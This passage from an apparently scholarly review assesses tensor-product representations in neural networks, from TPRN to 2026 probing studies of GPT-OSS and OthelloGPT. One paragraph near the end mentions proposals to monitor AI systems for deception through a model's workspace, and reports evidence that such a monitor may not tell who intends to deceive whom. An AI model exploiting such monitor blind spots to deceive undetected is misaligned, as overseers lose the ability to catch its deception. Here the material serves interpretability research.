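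Palangi and colleagues also didn't apply their analysis to the LSTMs that TPRN replaced. Those LSTMs already sort words by use, so telling whether TPRN's categories are any cleaner would require the same analysis of both.

All the findings come from one trained network. Palangi and colleagues expected good language networks to learn similar representations because they all learn from the same regularities in text. Training TPRN took about 13 hours on a single graphics processor, so they could have tested this by training it again from a different random start. Research on sparse autoencoders gives some reason for doubt. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of the features in one large autoencoder were shared between runs that differed only in their random start. But Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026),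 in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that recur carry most of the useful information. If TPRN behaves similarly, a role for determiners might reappear in every run while the fourteen uninterpreted roles change.

Palangi and his colleagues observed the roles without changing them. TPRN computes what it passes on directly from the role weights, so the roles can't be a mere by-product, as they could be in a network studied with probes. Still, the later layers might not use the difference between singular and plural. One could test this by changing a word's role and seeing whether the answer changes. Researchers later ran experiments of this kind on other networks.

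### From the network to the child

Palangi and colleagues suggest that speakers' minds hold such categories too. This suggestion is easier to judge if we separate two claims, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) does. The first is that a learner could acquire grammar from examples without innate knowledge of it, and the second is that children do learn it this way.

Networks can help test the first claim. *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018) points out that linguists' intuitions about what is learnable may be wrong, and that training a network on realistic input is a way to check them. TPRN is an imperfect check because its designers built in the division into symbols and roles, and because its input is unrealistic. Children hear at most about ten million words a year, according to *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*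 (2023), while the GloVe vectors TPRN uses were trained on billions. TPRN also went through its training questions twelve times.

Researchers have since tried to make the comparison fairer. The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, limits models to 100 million words of training text, and some of its early winners beat far larger models on a standard test of syntax. But Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, object that these models usually see the same text several times, whereas a child hears it once. They also found that models trained on child-like text generally do worse than people on tests of syntax, and that making the text more child-like has mixed effects.

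Better data would still not show that a child's mind stores grammar as symbols and roles. Palangi and colleagues attributed the match between roles and grammar to regularities in language that networks and linguists both pick up. If so, the match is evidence that the linguists' categories describe English well. A child could pick up the same regularities without storing them as symbols and roles, much as BiDAF's LSTMs seem to.

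## What did later researchers make of the claim?

There seems to be no published replication or detailed critique of TPRN, though either could exist in a less visible venue. Three later papers, all co-written by Smolensky, mention it briefly. *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (McCoy, Linzen and colleagues, 2018) lists it with other networks that use TPRs as an explicit component. *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (Soulos, McCoy and colleagues, 2019) borrows its quantization term for a new tool. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) counts it among networks with built-in TPRs, and says researchers typically designed such networks to be better at combining familiar parts in new ways, though Palangi and his colleagues mainly wanted internal states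 that people could interpret. None of these passages discusses whether TPRN's roles match grammar.

The closest thing to a criticism comes from *Emergent Semantic Proto-role Structure in Tensor Product Representations*, Singh and Smolensky's undated report on a later network. They wanted to measure how roles relate to annotated data, instead of relying on the "open-ended qualitative interpretation" that had been more common. They were describing earlier research in general, not TPRN in particular.

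### Networks with TPRs built in

*Tensor Product Generation Networks for Deep NLP Modeling* (Huang, Smolensky and colleagues, 2017) describes the Tensor Product Generation Network (TPGN), a captioning network that also appeared in TPRN's 2017 workshop paper. TPRN binds symbols to roles as it reads, whereas TPGN starts from an encoded plan for the whole caption and unbinds one word at a time. Huang and colleagues interpret this as producing a sequence of grammatical categories and retrieving a word for each. They reported that TPGN's internal states had "considerable grammatical content" and that it produced better captions than LSTMs.

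Huang, Deng and colleagues (2018) tested a closely related design more directly in *Attentive Tensor Product Learning*. They first trained a network to reproduce input sentences, without grammatical labels. For each word, the network computes an unbinding vector, which plays the same role as the subject vector that extracted *cats* from "cats chase dogs". They then trained a second network, this time with labels, to predict each word's part of speech from these vectors.

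The second network predicted the part of speech correctly 97.4% of the time on a standard set of *Wall Street Journal* sentences, against 97.3% for the Stanford tagger. Huang and colleagues took this as confirmation that the unbinding vectors capture grammar. The result is weak evidence because the network also receives the word itself, which is usually enough to predict the part of speech, and they reported no version without the unbinding vectors. They also reported beating an earlier LSTM by 3.5 to 4.4 points at parsing (working out the tree of phrases in a sentence), but only when they supplied the correct division into phrases.

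Researchers then applied TPRs to the Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. The TP-Transformer, as Singh and Smolensky describe it, has a list of learned role vectors in each layer and computes a weighted mixture of them for each word, much as TPRN does. But it has no list of symbols, so the vector for a word's content need not be a mixture of listed vectors. It can also replace the outer product with component-by-component multiplication of the two vectors, which takes less computation. Palangi and Smolensky both worked on a 2021 version for summarising text.

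Singh and Smolensky trained a small TP-Transformer with 50 roles to fill in missing words in web text. They then ran it on 1,960 sentences in which people had rated each participant in an event on 14 properties, such as whether it caused the event, was aware of it or changed state. The ratings formed eight clusters, including one that fits agents and one that fits instruments. Singh and Smolensky tested whether the role with the highest weight for a word predicted the word's cluster, and reported that some role vectors correspond to particular combinations of properties.

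This procedure is better than the one Palangi and his colleagues used, because the categories existed before anyone looked at the roles. But the properties describe who did what to whom, which is closer to meaning than to the parts of speech that TPRN's roles seemed to track. Later networks therefore provide some evidence that built-in roles pick up linguistic information, but none of it cleanly replicates the TPRN result.

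### Looking for TPRs in ordinary networks

In 2018, McCoy and colleagues asked whether ordinary recurrent networks, which lack TPRN's built-in roles and symbols, had learned the equivalent of a TPR through training.

Their test cases were networks with two halves. An encoder compresses a list of digits into a single vector $E$, and a decoder produces an output from that vector. McCoy and colleagues chose a set of roles, such as each digit's position from the left, and trained a separate model to imitate $E$ with a TPR:

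$$
\hat{E}=M\,\mathrm{vec}\Big(\sum_i \mathbf{f}_i\otimes\mathbf{r}_i\Big)
$$

Training sets the symbol vectors $\mathbf{f}$, the role vectors $\mathbf{r}$ and the matrix $M$, which stretches and rotates the result to fit the network's own coordinates. They then gave the imitation $\hat{E}$ to the original decoder, without retraining it, and counted how often it still produced the right output:

| Task | Position from left | Position from right | Both positions | Neighbouring digits | Same role for all |
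|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the list | 87% | 11% | 99% | 28% | 0% |
| Reverse the list | 6% | 99% | 100% | 18% | 0% |
| Sort the list | 90% | 90% | 92% | 88% | 89% |

The imitation is almost perfect with the right roles and useless with the wrong ones, so the method isn't so flexible that any roles would work. The right roles also depend on the task. Sorting digits doesn't require their original order, and a network trained to sort seems not to keep it, since giving every digit the same role, which discards the order, works nearly as well as any other choice of roles.

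McCoy and colleagues concluded that recurrent networks learn this kind of structure only when the task requires it. A system can answer many SQuAD questions by matching words, so an ordinary network trained on them might learn little about grammatical roles. TPRN, however, has to assign roles whether or not they help.

McCoy and colleagues applied the same method to four networks that encoded real sentences and found much less structure. They tested their imitation of one of these networks, InferSent, with a classifier that judged whether one sentence implies another. When every word had the same role, the classifier reached the same conclusion from the imitation as from the original 71% of the time. Roles based on position raised this only to 77%.

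The method required researchers to guess the roles. Soulos and colleagues removed this limitation with a tool called ROLE, which learns up to 50 roles while imitating another network. They pushed ROLE towards one role per word with a penalty based on the same idea as TPRN's quantization term. TPRN's penalty shapes the network that researchers want to understand, but ROLE's shapes only the tool, so any structure the tool finds must already have been in the other network.

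They applied ROLE to a network that translates commands into actions, for instance "jump opposite left" into two left turns and a jump. The decoder was right 94.8% of the time with ROLE's imitation, compared with 44% for the best roles they had devised by hand. When they replaced ROLE's soft mixtures with the single role of highest weight, accuracy fell to 81.7%. Training a new imitation on those single roles brought it back to 92.4%, so the mixtures mattered less than the initial drop suggested.

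The learned roles could also be interpreted. Role 30 occurs only with the word *and*, and role 8 marks the last word of a command before *after*. Soulos and colleagues wrote rules for assigning the roles that predicted every role correctly in 98.7% of new commands. That is a much fuller account than anyone has given of TPRN's 20 roles, though the commands come from a tiny artificial language.

Soulos and colleagues then tested whether the network used this structure. They subtracted the vector for one word in its role from $E$, added the vector for another word in the same role, and checked whether the decoder's actions changed accordingly. The actions usually did, even after several substitutions in a row. But ROLE gave no evidence of such structure in the same four sentence encoders as before.

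### Language models in 2026

By August 2026, McCoy and colleagues had extended the method to seven language models, including Llama-3.1-8b and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b. A language model has a separate vector for every token in every layer, so they first had to decide where to look for a representation of the whole sentence. They chose the full stop, the first token at which the model has processed the entire sentence. They trained a decoder to reconstruct the sentence from the full stop's vector, then replaced that vector with a TPR approximation of it.

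For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the roles subject, verb and object gave perfect results. But the subject of these sentences is always the second word, so the roles could equally well be positions. When McCoy and colleagues used sentences of varied structure to separate the two possibilities, roles based on a word's position did much better than roles based on its place in the grammar. This counts against the idea that a network on its own will generally organise a sentence by grammatical role.

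The result was different when the task depended on grammar. McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-OSS six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, running short pieces of Python, and turning sentences into the passive, the present tense or a question. In every layer, they replaced the model's vectors for the variable part of the input with TPR imitations. Roles specific to the task, such as "adjective describing the object" for sentences, worked best and kept GPT-OSS within 2.4 percentage points of its normal accuracy on every task.

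They also edited the model's internal state. For the sentence "The spy helped the clever poet", they subtracted the vector for *clever* as an adjective of the object and added the one for *clever* as an adjective of the subject, so that GPT-OSS would respond as if given "The clever spy helped the poet". Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time on average. Moving a relative clause from the object to the subject worked in 95.8% of cases, even though a verb in the clause then had to change from singular to plural. In a further experiment, edits that followed only word order mostly failed. TPRN has had no such test, so there is now better evidence that GPT-OSS uses its roles than there is for TPRN, which has roles built in.

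McCoy and colleagues also tested whether the model might store "*cats* as subject" and "*cats* as object" as two unrelated items, with no shared vector for *cats* or for *subject*. They withheld some pairs of symbol and role while fitting the imitation, then tested it on inputs that contained them. If the pairs were unrelated, the imitation could do no better than chance at matching the unfamiliar symbols to their roles. Three withheld pairs have six possible arrangements, so it would be right at most a sixth of the time. For GPT-OSS, it did substantially better than chance on every task except arithmetic. The question doesn't arise for TPRN, because its design separates symbols from roles.

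The 2026 study leaves TPRN's main question open, however, because the researchers specified the roles themselves. They wanted to study how networks represent structure without also having to discover which features the networks represent. Palangi and his colleagues had instead fixed how TPRN represents structure and asked which features it learned. A good fit also doesn't prove that the network uses every distinction in the researchers' scheme, since a detailed set of roles can fit a network that uses a simpler set. And the sentences came from templates with a restricted vocabulary, so they were much tidier than SQuAD's questions.

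### Limitivism

McCoy and colleagues present their results as support for limitivism, the position Smolensky put forward in 1988 that neural networks approach symbol systems in the limit but in practice realise them only approximately. Limitivism lies between two older views of what neural networks imply for theories of the mind. Eliminativists hold that the success of networks lets us do without symbols. Implementationalists, including Fodor and Pylyshyn, hold that a network can behave like a symbol system only by implementing one.

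One of their arguments is that the edits to GPT-OSS usually worked but sometimes failed, as one would expect if its symbols were approximate. This argument is not very strong, because some edits would fail even in a network with exact symbols if the roles the researchers used in their analysis were slightly wrong.

McCoy and colleagues' other, more interesting argument uses the decoder, which had trained only on real full-stop vectors from GPT-OSS's middle layer. For sentences of varied structure, it reconstructed 71% correctly from the real vectors but 96% from the TPR imitations. They infer that the real vectors contain a noisy version of a TPR, which the decoder learned to use, and that the imitations supply a clean version. That is a reasonable explanation, but the decoder is a separate network, so the result doesn't establish that GPT-OSS itself uses the same structure at the full stop.

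McCoy and colleagues don't commit to a particular limit, which might be unlimited training, unlimited size, zero noise, or soft choices becoming hard ones. TPRN's quantization term makes it an unusually explicit case of the last. They also think the departures from exact symbols may be useful, for example in combining strict rules with the looser statistical patterns of ordinary language. Palangi and colleagues had hoped for much the same from soft selection in TPRN.

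### Do other methods find the same structure?

In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), Zhang and McCoy argue that TPRs explain why several popular ways of interpreting networks work. For example, a linear probe that identifies the subject of a sentence does the same thing as unbinding the subject role. Probes they built directly from a TPR imitation performed about as well as probes trained in the usual way. The imitation accounted for over 90% of the variance in models designed to turn a text into a single vector, but for general language models they report only "over 60%", which could leave a good deal unexplained. All their sentences also followed one template ("the actor will see the chef"), so the subject again always appears in the same position.

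Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) provided evidence from outside Smolensky's circle in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*. They studied OthelloGPT, a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Earlier researchers had found that its internal state encodes the board, using a separate direction for each of the 192 combinations of a square and its contents (empty, own piece or opponent's piece). Lee's team instead learned one vector per square and one per kind of contents, and combined them as a TPR. The TPR was also 99% accurate, with 57.5% as many parameters as the separate directions.

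The saving is less impressive than it looks, because only the differences between a square's three scores matter. Two directions per square are therefore enough, which alone would reduce the count to about 67% of the original. The vectors for the squares are more persuasive. Plotted in three dimensions, they reproduce the rows and columns of the board, although the probe received the squares as unordered labels. Still, a board is close to an ideal case for roles and symbols, because it consists of squares with contents.

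Results that appeared in November 2026 are harder to reconcile with a simple TPR account. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested three language models on sentences such as "The doctor treated the lawyer" and its reverse. They focused on the workspace, a small part of the models' internal state whose contents researchers can translate into words. Other researchers had proposed using it to monitor AI systems for deception. Such a monitor would have to distinguish "the model plans to deceive the user" from "the user plans to deceive the model".

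A linear probe applied to a model's full internal state at the end of the sentence was at least 97.5% accurate at detecting whether a given person was the agent. Applied to the workspace, its accuracy was only 57% to 59%, no better than on a random part of the state of the same size. So the models represent who did what to whom, but the workspace seems to hold the concepts largely without their roles. If TPRs describe these models, they describe some parts better than others.

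Dawlah and colleagues also trained the probe on some pairs of people, such as doctor and nurse, and tested it on others, such as driver and passenger. Given the full state at the person's own word, the probe was only 59% to 64% accurate, where guessing would get 50%. If the models marked every agent with the same vector, the probe should have done far better.

But a TPR need not contain such a mark. It represents "doctor as agent" as a product of two vectors, so the effect of being an agent depends on the vector for *doctor*, and a linear probe trained to detect that effect on *doctor* may miss it on *driver*. The low scores are therefore compatible with a TPR, but also with a model that stores each word's role separately. The withheld pairs in McCoy and colleagues' study better distinguish these two possibilities. The practical problem remains for anyone trying to read a network's internal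 state, but TPRN has an advantage because a researcher can look up a word's role directly.
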